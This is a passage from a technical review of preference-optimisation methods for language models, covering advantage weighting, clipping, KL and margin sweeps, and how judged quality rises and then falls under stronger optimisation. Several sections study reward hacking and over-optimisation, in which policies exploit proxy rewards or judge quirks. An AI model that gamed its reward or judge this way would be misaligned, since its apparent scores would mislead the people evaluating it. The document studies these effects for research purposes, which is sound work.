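|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| DPO on fresh responses | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Imitating the best of four | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

DAR came first on all three tasks. The most informative comparison is with imitating the best of four responses. Exponential weighting reduces to this method for a single prompt when λ is very small. The two methods were level on summarisation, and DAR led by 4.4 points on helpfulness. The PPO result probably understates how well PPO can perform, since He and colleagues found it very sensitive to its settings and point to better implementations elsewhere.

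He and colleagues also argue that DAR avoids over-optimisation, citing the length of its responses. Its summaries averaged 250 characters, compared with 409 for imitation of the best of four. On helpfulness, its answers averaged 362 characters, compared with 654 for DPO on fresh responses. Long answers are a common symptom of over-optimisation, but a model can also exploit a judge with short ones. The win rates don't show whether DAR avoids over-optimisation either, because they come from the best checkpoint and so leave out any later decline.

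A second experiment started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through preference training, and used a reward model fitted to human preferences. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the starting model scored 8.40, DAR 8.53 and RLOO 8.50. Scores varied by about 0.07 between runs, so the experiment does not show whether DAR or RLOO is better.

### What the clip does to λ

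He and colleagues tried four values of λ on the helpfulness task, keeping α/λ at 10%. A value of 0.05 worked best, 0.01 and 0.03 came close, and only 0.1 was clearly worse. This seems odd given the effective sample sizes above, which suggest that a single response should dominate the update at all four settings.

The clip at 20 prevents that. Leaving the reference weight aside, exp(A/0.05) reaches 20 at A = 0.05 · ln 20 = 0.15, so every response with a normalised advantage above 0.15 gets the same weight, whether it is slightly better than average or the best in the batch. For example, if four responses have normalised advantages of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.3, the first has almost 9 million times the weight of the second without the clip. The clip gives both a weight of 20. The other two have almost no weight, so the effective sample size is 2.

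| λ | Advantage at which the weight reaches 20 | Share of responses with weights between 1/20 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 0.03 | 0.09 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 24% |

The last column assumes normally distributed advantages. At all four settings, most responses have either the maximum weight or almost none, so the algorithm comes close to training equally on responses that beat the average and ignoring the rest. That may explain why results varied so little across the sweep. This explanation is inferred from the algorithm. He and colleagues did not test it, although they remark that the two lowest values did well under "a conservative weight clip of 20".

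The inference does not explain why λ = 0.1 was worse. One possible cause is that α rose along with λ. With α/λ fixed at 10%, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.1 also doubles the penalty on drift from the reference policy. In a separate sweep at λ = 0.05, raising α/λ from 10% to 80% led to shorter responses and lower win rates.

The reference weight moves the clipping point a little. At the standard settings, the advantage a response needs to reach the maximum rises by 0.005 for each nat by which the current policy favours it over the reference policy. A response 20 nats above the reference needs an advantage of 0.25 instead of 0.15.

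If the clip accounts for most of the effect, its value should matter more than λ, and the remaining ablations are consistent with that. A clip of 20 beat both higher and lower values. The number of samples per prompt mattered little, and even one response per prompt gave nearly the best win rate, although a single response has no group mean to subtract, so its weight depends on the plain reward. In all of these ablations, Qwen2-72B-Instruct both supplied the training rewards and judged the results, so a setting that exploited its quirks would have looked good.

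Weights can also saturate without a clip when the rewards take only a few values. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) trained language models with weights proportional to exp(R/τ), where R is the reward and τ plays the role of λ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy stayed between 74.4% and 75.8% for every τ from 0.1 to 0.5, but fell sharply from τ = 1 upwards, to as low as 31.7% at τ = 10. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a correct answer has only 1.1 times the weight of a wrong one at τ = 10, so the model learns little. The ratio is 7.4 at τ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Once wrong answers carry almost no weight, lowering τ further has little effect, because the correct answers all have equal weight.

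Countdown, a number puzzle, was more sensitive. The best τ was 0.1 with eight responses per prompt and 0.3 with four. A program can check the answers in both tasks, so heavy weights amplify few scoring errors. That protection is missing when a judge model rates how helpful an answer is.

### Fixed targets and linear weights

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues found that exponential weights could make training unstable. The version of advantage-weighted regression they describe has no clip, and the loss exploded at λ = 0.1, so they ran it at λ = 1. It was then stable on the helpfulness and harmlessness data with models of 125 million and 1 billion parameters, but unstable at every setting they tried with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on questions from Stack Exchange. With Dolly, another model of that size, performance dropped straight away.

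Their alternative, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), aims at a fixed target instead of reweighting samples:

L = (log π(y|x) − log π_init(y|x) − A(x, y) / λ)²

Here π_init is the model from before reinforcement learning. The method applies this loss to each token, and a separate network estimates the baseline. For A = 1 and λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the log probability is 10 nats above the initial model's. The first gradient step multiplies ∇log π by 20, whereas the exponential weight would multiply it by 22,026. A token with an advantage of −1 is pushed down equally hard, which never happens with exponential weights. The push shrinks as the policy nears the target, much as in IPO, and reverses beyond it. Because the target is relative to the initial model, repeated rounds do not compound as they do in advantage-weighted regression.

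APA reached a higher reward than PPO or advantage-weighted regression on the same amount of data, usually with similar or less drift. GPT-4 also preferred its Stack Exchange answers to PPO's. In the only sweep of λ, which compared 0.1 with 1 on the smallest model with one seed, λ determined both the drift and the reward at which training levelled off. Dolly required λ = 1 for stable training. The reward curves use the same reward model as training, so they could not reveal over-optimisation.

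The fixed target is a drawback when the data are also fixed, because the squared loss constrains the policy only on the responses in the dataset. Zhu and colleagues found that APA did not carry over to training without fresh samples.

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, designed a method for exactly that setting. Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL) gives each response a weight of

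w = A(x, y) · clip(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)

and drops every response with a negative advantage. The ratio corrects for the fact that the policy moves away from the reference policy while the data stay the same. The advantage enters linearly, so a response with twice the advantage gets twice the weight. There is no temperature to tune, since multiplying all the advantages by a constant works like a change of learning rate.

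In practice, A-LoL weights high-advantage responses more heavily than its formula implies, because it also samples training examples in proportion to their advantage. A response's expected contribution therefore grows with A². In an ablation, this sampling beat uniform sampling with negative advantages set to zero, where the contribution grows only with A. The comparison nearly tests the effect of a heavier weight, but uniform sampling also spent training steps on examples with zero weight, which may explain some of the difference.

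Baheti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the preferred responses from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. About a third of those responses had negative advantages. On inspection, 26 of the 50 with the lowest advantages were unsafe, even though the raters had preferred them to the alternative. Weighting by the advantage instead of the plain reward raised the average score, as measured by a separate reward model, from 55.1 to 57.3. DPO scored higher, at 58.6, but the judges disagreed with that ranking.

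| Method | Reward model score | Helpfulness win rate, GPT-4 | Helpfulness win rate, people | Safety win rate, GPT-4 | Safety win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6 | 41.2% | 47.8% | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% | 46.7% |
| A-LoL, ratio computed per token | 57.6 | 54.7% | 49.3% | 73.2% | 63.3% |

The win rates compare each method's responses with the preferred responses in the test set, and ties are counted separately. Each human safety figure is based on fewer than 50 comparisons. GPT-4's helpfulness ratings are the strongest evidence, with about 250 comparisons per method, and DPO did much worse than A-LoL on them despite its higher reward. DPO's responses were also more than 50% longer than A-LoL's.

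The clip matters as much in A-LoL as in DAR. Without it, the loss soon stopped being a valid number. An ε of 0.9 worked slightly better than 0.2, but 66% of the ratios were still above the upper limit of 1.9 and 23% below the lower limit of 0.1, so the correction was one of two constants for about nine in ten responses. The per-token version clipped only 24% of its ratios, and its responses were the most varied of any A-LoL version.

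### Advantages from a teacher or from single steps

All of these methods depend on a score for the whole response. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, took the advantage from a larger teacher model instead. They trained the teacher with DPO and compared it with a copy from before DPO. A token's advantage is proportional to the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, so it is positive if DPO made the teacher more likely to choose that token. The small student model writes responses, and the two teachers supply advantages for their most likely next tokens at every position. The student's loss is

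L = fine-tuning loss − γ · Σ π(token) · log(π_DPO(token) / π_ref(token))

where π is the student, π_ref is the teacher before DPO, and the sum runs over positions and candidate tokens. The coefficient γ is a weight on the advantage term and has nothing to do with a target margin. The loss contains no KL penalty. On its own, the advantage term would be best served by a student that always chose the token with the highest ratio, so only the fine-tuning loss holds the student back.

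Comparing the two teachers improves the student considerably. In one ablation, Gao, Wan and colleagues removed the reference teacher and trained a 1.8-billion-parameter student to match only the DPO teacher's preferences. Its win rate against a student trained with the full method was 36.6%, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

They also varied γ for this student, searching values between 0.5 and 5. Reward accuracy, measured using the student's average log probability as the reward, rose with γ. The score from a separate reward model also rose until γ passed 3, then fell. They attribute the fall to over-optimisation of the advantage term. This is a clearer case of over-optimisation than any of the λ sweeps because the loss did not use the reward model, although they did use it to select checkpoints. However, they may have seen the decline at only one value of γ, since 5 was the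 only value above 3 in their search.

For an agent that takes many actions before it gets a reward, the difficulty is knowing which action deserves the credit. GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage, so a useless search in a successful episode gets as much encouragement as the search that found the answer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, added a step-level advantage. Their method converts each action and its context into a vector and scores it by how closely it resembles steps from successful episodes. The final advantage is a mixture:

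A = (A_episode + ω · A_step) / (1 + ω)

The main experiments set ω to 0.5, which gives the step-level part a third of the total weight. On seven question-answering benchmarks that required a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 39.2%, compared with 34.7% when trained with GRPO.

When Jiang and colleagues varied ω, larger values made training steadier and brought faster gains early on, but the final reward was slightly lower. They attribute this to step-level scores helping most while successes are rare, and to the bias in those scores doing more harm once the policy is good. One of their worked examples illustrates such a bias. Two searches received step-level advantages of +0.42 and +0.22, but the correct final answer received −0.47, so a larger ω would have discouraged that answer more. The sweep tracked only training reward. Because of the division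 by 1 + ω, it also changed the mixture of the two advantages more than the overall strength of the update.

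## How judged quality rises and then falls

The sweeps of advantage weights covered too few settings, or relied too heavily on the training reward, to show how judged quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. The fullest curves come from direct alignment algorithms. Rafailov and colleagues trained dozens of policies with different values of β, then compared each policy's distance from the reference model with how often a judge preferred its responses.

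### The β sweep

The experiment covered 63 combinations of training method (DPO, IPO or SLiC), β (seven values) and model size (1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters), using the Pythia family of open language models. Each model first learned to summarise Reddit posts by supervised fine-tuning, then trained for one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's human-written ones, seeing the two summaries in random order. Rafailov and colleagues also saved four intermediate checkpoints per run and measured the KL divergence from the reference policy.

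With all three methods, a smaller β led to a larger KL divergence, and the win rate rose with the divergence up to a point and then fell. Training a different model, Gemma-2-2B, on dialogue data with DPO and SLiC produced a similar trade-off. Correcting for response length changed the curve but did not remove the fall.

Judged quality also fell within single runs. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a small β, the win rate was highest after about 25% of the epoch and then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. The peak came after about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at the batch size of 128, soon after the learning rate finished warming up at 150 updates. Memorisation of individual pairs is an unlikely cause of the decline, since no pair had yet been repeated.

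At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones, had lower win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to over-optimisation.

IPO held up better than DPO and SLiC. It drifted less at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate hardly fell. One likely reason is that its loss rises again if the log-ratio difference h exceeds the target of 1/β, which moves h back toward the target. SLiC's loss here, max(0, 1 − βh), reaches zero at the same target and stays there, so it does not correct overshoot. SLiC behaved much like DPO, so correcting overshoot may matter more than ceasing to increase h at the target. However, the sweep did not isolate this feature, and the large IPO models may not have drifted far enough for their win rates to fall much.

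### The fitted curve

To summarise the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL

R is quality, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. (This a is unrelated to the length-averaged log-probability difference in the earlier table of losses.) The square root is there because, for small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Doubling a small change quadruples the divergence but doubles d.

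The peak is where the slope is zero. Writing the formula as ad − b · d · log d and differentiating gives

R′(d) = a − b · log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1 and d = exp(a/b − 1)

The second derivative, −b/d, is negative for positive b, so this is a maximum. Its height is b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = e ≈ 2.72, which is a KL divergence of e², or about 7.4 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | R(d) for a = 1, b = 0.5 |
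|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 5.48 | 0.82 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 |

The formula gives zero when there is no drift, but a fine-tuned model already wins some comparisons before preference training, so R is easiest to read as the gain over the starting model.

Every curve of this form has the same shape once it is rescaled. If x is the drift d divided by its value at the peak, the gain is x · (1 − log x) times the peak gain. A run that stops at a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak has x = 0.5 and achieves 85% of the peak gain, while one that continues to four times that divergence has x = 2 and ends with 61%. If the formula is right, overshooting the peak loses more of the gain than undershooting it by the same factor.

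The location of the peak is hard to estimate precisely, however, because it depends exponentially on a/b. Raising a/b from 2 to 2.2 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 11.0, so a 10% error in the fitted ratio can change the recommended KL divergence by about 50%.

The formula fitted the win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results support using the square root but don't show that the logarithm is correct. The choice between the formula and the quadratic in d matters outside the measured range. At four times the best KL divergence, d is twice its best value. The quadratic, which is symmetric about its peak, predicts that none of the gain remains there, while the logarithmic formula predicts that 61% does.

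Developers also don't set the KL divergence directly; it results from training. A long run at a large β and a short run at a small β can reach the same divergence, but the resulting policies may not be equally good. The curve describes the policies in the sweep, and a developer still has to find out which β and how many steps produce a given point on it.

### A sweep of the target margin

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, found a similar hump by varying the target margin instead of β. Their loss is

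L = max(0, γ − M)

where M is the average log probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A pair pushes at full strength while M is below γ and stops once M exceeds it. The method has no β and no reference policy. Its γ is in nats per token, so it corresponds to γ/β in SimPO.

SimPO becomes RePO as β grows without limit and γ/β stays fixed. SimPO scales each pair's gradient by a logistic function of how far the pair's margin is from the target, γ/β, and a larger β makes that function steeper. For a pair that falls short of the target by 0.1 nats per token, the factor is 0.52 at β = 1, 0.73 at β = 10 and almost exactly 1 at β = 100. For a pair that exceeds the target by the same amount, the factor is 0.48, 0.27 and almost zero.

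A larger γ therefore keeps more pairs in training for longer. At γ = 0.4, 48% of pairs were past the cutoff at step 200 of 467, and 58% at step 400.

Wu and colleagues tried γ values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a GPT-4 model compares each response with a fixed baseline's. Quality rose and then fell for both models as γ increased. The length-corrected win rate was highest at a γ between 0.4 and 0.6. The uncorrected win rate peaked at 0.4 for Llama and at 0.6 for Gemma, and Gemma's dropped sharply at 0.8. The average margin on the training pairs kept rising with γ, so it did not indicate the decline.

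At γ = 0, the loss still trains the policy on every pair it ranks wrongly, although the paper describes this setting as the absence of preference training. The left end of the paper's curve therefore shows the effect of light preference training.

Without a reference policy, Wu and colleagues had no KL divergence to plot. They instead used the mean margin within each training batch as d in the same formula, and report that the curve fitted the win rates accurately. The mean margin is attractive for monitoring because it needs no extra computation, but it is a weaker measure of drift. It covers only the responses in the dataset, so it cannot show how far the policy's own outputs have moved. It also rises with γ almost by construction, so if the win rate rises and then falls as γ increases, it will do the same when plotted against the mean margin, whether or not the margin causes the decline.

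In another experiment, lowering γ steadily from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked well, but keeping it high (1.0 to 0.8) or low (0 to 0.2) throughout did not. This fits the early peaks in the β sweep, since a falling γ pushes hard at the start and then stops pushing on more and more pairs.

### Why a fall is not inevitable

Some sweeps show only improvement over the range they cover. Meng and colleagues varied β in both DPO and SimPO on a Mistral-7B model that they had fine-tuned on open data. Raising β reduced drift in both methods, though less in SimPO, where β scales the reward and is not a KL coefficient. A smaller β gave better win rates on AlpacaEval 2 despite the extra drift. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, a large β such as 10 did better.

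Their explanation is that staying close to the reference policy helps little when that policy is weak. The Mistral starting model was much weaker, with a length-corrected win rate of 8.4%, compared with 26.0% for the Llama model. These results are compatible with quality rising and then falling, because the two models could be on opposite sides of their peaks. They also show that a β too small for one model may be too large for another.

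Wu and colleagues also ran SimPO with β at 1, 3, 5 and 10 on the Llama and Gemma models, holding the target fixed in nats per token. Win rates rose and then levelled off. With the target fixed this way, a larger β mainly sharpens the cutoff, and as β grows without limit SimPO becomes RePO, which performed about as well as SimPO at β = 10. Raising β in this sweep therefore does not keep pushing the policy further from its starting point, so there was no reason to expect win rates to fall.

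*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account. It covers methods such as best-of-n sampling, which leave the model unchanged and use a proxy reward to select among its responses. The paper ranks the responses by proxy reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and analyses how true quality varies along that scale. It concludes that average true quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The curve of average quality against selection strength can take four shapes, and the slopes of true quality at the two ends of the scale determine which one occurs.

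| True quality at the lowest proxy scores | True quality at the highest proxy scores | Predicted effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rising or flat | Rising or flat | Steady gain |
| Rising | Falling | Gain, then decline |
| Falling | Rising | Decline, then recovery |
| Falling or flat | Falling or flat | Immediate decline |

The second row shows the familiar rise and fall. For example, suppose a response at proxy percentile u, written as a fraction from 0 to 1, has true quality u − ½u²⁰. Quality then rises with the proxy score up to about the 89th percentile and falls to 0.5 at the top. Choosing the best of n responses by proxy score gives an average true quality of 0.48 at n = 1, 0.75 at n = 8 and 0.60 at n = 64, while the average proxy percentile rises from 50% to 89% to 98%. The proxy ranks most responses correctly, and stronger selection lowers average quality only once it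 concentrates on the few that the proxy overrates.

The first row covers a proxy that ranks every response correctly. An example is the true reward plus a constant, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses as its counterexample. The row also covers many proxies with errors, as long as the highest-scoring responses are better than those scored just below them.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem behind the table too strongly, because they allow true quality to vary in any way along the proxy scale. Suppose true quality is u − u¹⁰ + ½u¹⁰⁰. It rises at both ends of the scale, so according to the table it should improve steadily under best-of-n. But its average is 0.41 at n = 1, 0.53 at n = 4, 0.31 at n = 50 and 0.46 at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of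 selection.

With best-of-n, the true quality of the selected response changes direction at most once as n grows, if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Even then, the slopes at the ends do not fully determine the shape. If quality starts to fall at a low enough proxy score, increasing n lowers the quality of the selected response from the start.

With that extra condition, the result also applies to the exact solution of the RLHF objective for a fixed reward model, with 1/β as the selection strength. DPO training fits the theory less closely because its implicit reward changes throughout the run and, with one label per pair, its loss has no finite optimum. The four shapes are therefore best treated as possibilities to look for in a DPO sweep.

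Khalaf and colleagues tested their methods with small proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained the proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs, in some cases with noise in 25% of the labels, and used each one to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where true reward rose and then fell, they could find the best setting and stop there. They note that when a proxy conflicts with the true reward throughout, the best choice is to use the reference model unchanged.

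### Model sizes, judges and repeat runs

The main β sweep used one training run for each combination of method, size and β. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points, before counting any variation between training runs. A difference of a few points between neighbouring values of β could therefore be noise. Picking the best of several checkpoints also tends to exaggerate the later decline, because the highest score is partly luck. The hump recurs across methods and model sizes, which is much better evidence for it than any single curve.

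GPT-4 models judged the outputs in both the β sweep and the RePO sweep. No human ratings confirm where the peaks are or that people would notice the same decline. A judge biased towards longer or more formal answers could move a peak in either direction.

The largest gap in the evidence is model scale. Bigger models over-optimised less in the β sweep, but three sizes from one family are too few to show whether over-optimisation would shrink further in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The RePO models are slightly larger, at 8 and 9 billion parameters, but they come from a sweep of γ rather than β.

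Later work has concentrated on remedies. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) weight each pair by the ratio of its two responses' probability under the current policy to their probability under the reference policy. They report that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when β is small, where over-optimisation was most severe in the original sweep.

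In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 34 billion parameters. They trained several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the dataset and favoured responses to which all the policies assigned high probability. This method beat ordinary DPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and also performed well on Yi-34B. The Yi-34B result is only indirect evidence of over-optimisation at that size, since combining several models can help for other reasons. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full β sweep, measuring both KL divergence and win rates, on a model larger than the original 6.9 billion parameters.

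## Reward accuracy and performance on unseen prompts

Measuring win rates at every point of a sweep takes a lot of resources, so developers would like a less demanding measure that peaks when judged quality does. The training margin did not do this in the RePO sweep, where it kept rising after the win rate had started to fall. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs looks more promising because the policy has not trained on them, but a heavier weight can raise this accuracy while lowering judged quality. There is much less evidence about how the policy handles prompts unlike its training data.

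### SimPO's sweep of the target margin

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraChat, an open conversation dataset, and then trained it with SimPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using different values of the target margin γ. In SimPO, reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher average log probability per token. Reward accuracy rose with γ, but the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell.

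They also compared γ = 0 with a tuned value for two starting models. The second, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was trained on pairs of its own responses that a separate reward model had ranked.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Win rate at γ = 0 | Win rate at the tuned γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | AlpacaEval 2 | 16.8% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | Arena-Hard | 11.7% | 16.6% |
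| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 20.5% | 21.0% |

The target margin clearly helped the first model. For the second, instruction-tuned model, the differences are smaller than the standard error, which is between 1.5 and 2 points on benchmarks of 805 and 500 questions. This model was stronger to begin with, and its preference pairs were closer to its own writing. Either could explain the different result, and the ablation can't separate them.

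Raising γ also lowered the average log probability of the chosen responses and flattened its distribution. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the average log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose both start at −1.0 nats per token, and training moves the chosen response to −1.4 and the rejected one to −2.2. The loss improves because the gap has grown from 0 to 0.8 nats per token. But the typical probability of each token in the chosen response has fallen from 37% to 25%, and over 200 tokens the response's total log probability has fallen by 80 nats.

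Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated. In SimPO, the same log probabilities score the responses in each pair and determine what the policy writes, so changing them to separate the pairs more widely may make generation worse. They left this hypothesis for later work to test.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, saw the same drop in likelihood with a different reward. Their reward depends on how evenly information is spread across a response, measured by how the log probability varies from token to token. The loss does not include the average log probability, yet this average fell more sharply for the chosen responses when the target margin was larger.

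The win rates are less clear. The experiment covered seven values of γ/β between 0.1 and 1.3, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.6% at the smallest value, 63.2% at 0.3 and 59.6% at the largest, but the results in between were uneven and repeat runs varied by about 2.5 points. Mistral-7B-Instruct did best at the smallest value, with 34.3%, and fell as low as 21.9% at larger values. It was trained on responses written by the Llama model, which may have made it more fragile. The experiment therefore supports the link between the target margin and likelihood, but adds little evidence that quality rises and then falls as the margin grows.

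### What reward accuracy leaves out

Reward accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, most of them written before training started, while the win rate is measured on responses the current policy generates. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes the problem in terms of prevalence, since accuracy on stored pairs does not account for how likely the policy is to produce those responses.

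For example, suppose a policy gives the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt a probability of 2% each, and all other responses a total of 96%. After training, the chosen response has 1%, the rejected one 0.01%, and the rest 98.99%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly by a comfortable margin. Yet about 99% of the time users see one of the other responses, and the pair contains no information about whether those are any good. Real responses are hundreds of tokens long, so the probability of any one response in the dataset is far smaller than in this example.

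Accuracy also ignores the size of the margin. A pair counts as correct whether its margin is 0.01 or 10. If a larger γ corrects the ranking of a few nearly tied pairs, accuracy rises by a point or two, even though the same change has widened the margins of thousands of other pairs and changed the policy substantially.

In DPO, as in IPO, the chosen response can have a higher implicit reward than the rejected one and still be less likely under the trained policy, because the implicit reward is relative to the reference policy. Meng and colleagues found this in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly.

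*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models it tested scored below 60%. The open model Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42%, or 54% with each log probability divided by the response's length.

A smaller β should in principle raise ranking accuracy. With the 60–40 split of raters used earlier, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the optimal log-ratio difference from about 4 nats to 8. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 6 nats, the optimal policy would therefore rank the pair wrongly at β = 0.1 but correctly at β = 0.05. Actual models fall far short of this. For Zephyr, exact optimisation would give a ranking accuracy of at least 90% at every β in the range the paper considered.

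The same paper found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the policy is close to the reference policy, but move in opposite directions once the policy has moved too far from it. SimPO's sweep fits this pattern, since its reward accuracy is a ranking accuracy based on length-averaged log-probabilities.

### Accuracy across the β sweep

Part of the divergence between reward accuracy and win rate in SimPO's sweep could have come from the prompts, because reward accuracy used held-out preference pairs while win rate used AlpacaEval 2's questions. The β sweep on Reddit summarisation removes most of that difference in prompts. Rafailov and colleagues measured both outcomes on held-out examples of the task the policies had trained on, and the two measures still diverged.

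For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preference data better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, higher accuracy did not go with a higher win rate. The training loss was no better at predicting the win rate.

Accuracy may still be a fair guide to the win rate early in training, when the policy is near the reference, even if the correlation between them is near zero over a whole sweep. If accuracy climbs steadily while the win rate climbs and then falls, the positive correlation in the first half cancels out the negative correlation in the second. But a developer who sees only the accuracy can't tell whether a run's win rate is still rising or has started to fall.

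### Separate reward models with similar accuracy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied separate reward models, which make it easier to tell a poor reward from poor optimisation. They trained ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each model as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

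For each combination, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with identical settings. They divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's to get the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivered. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the proxies in the same order. More accurate proxies therefore tended to deliver a larger share of the gain, but proxies with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

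Wen and colleagues offer a simple model of what accuracy would imply if a proxy's errors were pure noise. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations s for the gold reward and e for the noise. They solved the resulting integral numerically, but it has a short closed form:

accuracy = 50% + arctan(s/e) / 180°, with the arctangent in degrees

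Choosing a response with one more point of proxy reward then brings, on average, s²/(s² + e²) points of gold reward.

| Accuracy of the proxy | Gold reward per extra point of proxy reward |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

In this model, two proxies with the same accuracy always deliver the same share, and stronger selection never lowers the gold reward. The experiments contradicted both predictions. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. The errors were evidently not independent noise, so which responses they affected also mattered.

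The choice of test pairs mattered for the same reason. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the chosen responses came from the middle of the quality ranking and the rejected ones from lower down. For PPO, it was most predictive on pairs of high-ranking and mid-ranking responses. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO optimising more aggressively, so that the policy soon produces responses near the top of the ranking and the proxy has to tell those apart.

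Taking the test responses from the starting model did not reliably help. It raised the rank correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The optimised policy's responses differ from the starting model's.

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about the weight. Every PPO run used a KL penalty of zero, so the experiments do not show how the usefulness of accuracy as a guide changes with β.

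### Likelihood and its warning signs

The drop in likelihood that accompanied a large γ did not necessarily cause the decline. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this by directly varying the strength of training. They used two instruction-tuned models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and trained them on UltraFeedback, which has 62,600 training pairs, and a proprietary dataset of more than 100,000. For each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC, they tried six values of the main coefficient, which was β for DPO, the KL coefficient for IPO, and the weight on a term that keeps the chosen response likely for the hinge loss.

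The quality evaluation used 433 prompts covering tasks such as coding, reasoning and writing to a set length. A reward model scored each policy's response and a competitor's, such as one from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The logistic function of the difference between the two scores gave a win probability.

Quality was highest when the chosen responses had intermediate likelihoods. When Shi and colleagues plotted win probability against the average log probability of the chosen responses, a curve with a single bend fitted about 25% more closely than a straight line. The policies that made the chosen responses most likely and the rejected ones least likely did not perform best. For DPO and IPO, very large gaps between these likelihoods coincided with falling quality after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the single epoch. Response length does not explain the pattern, since it did not correlate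 significantly with the likelihood of the chosen responses.

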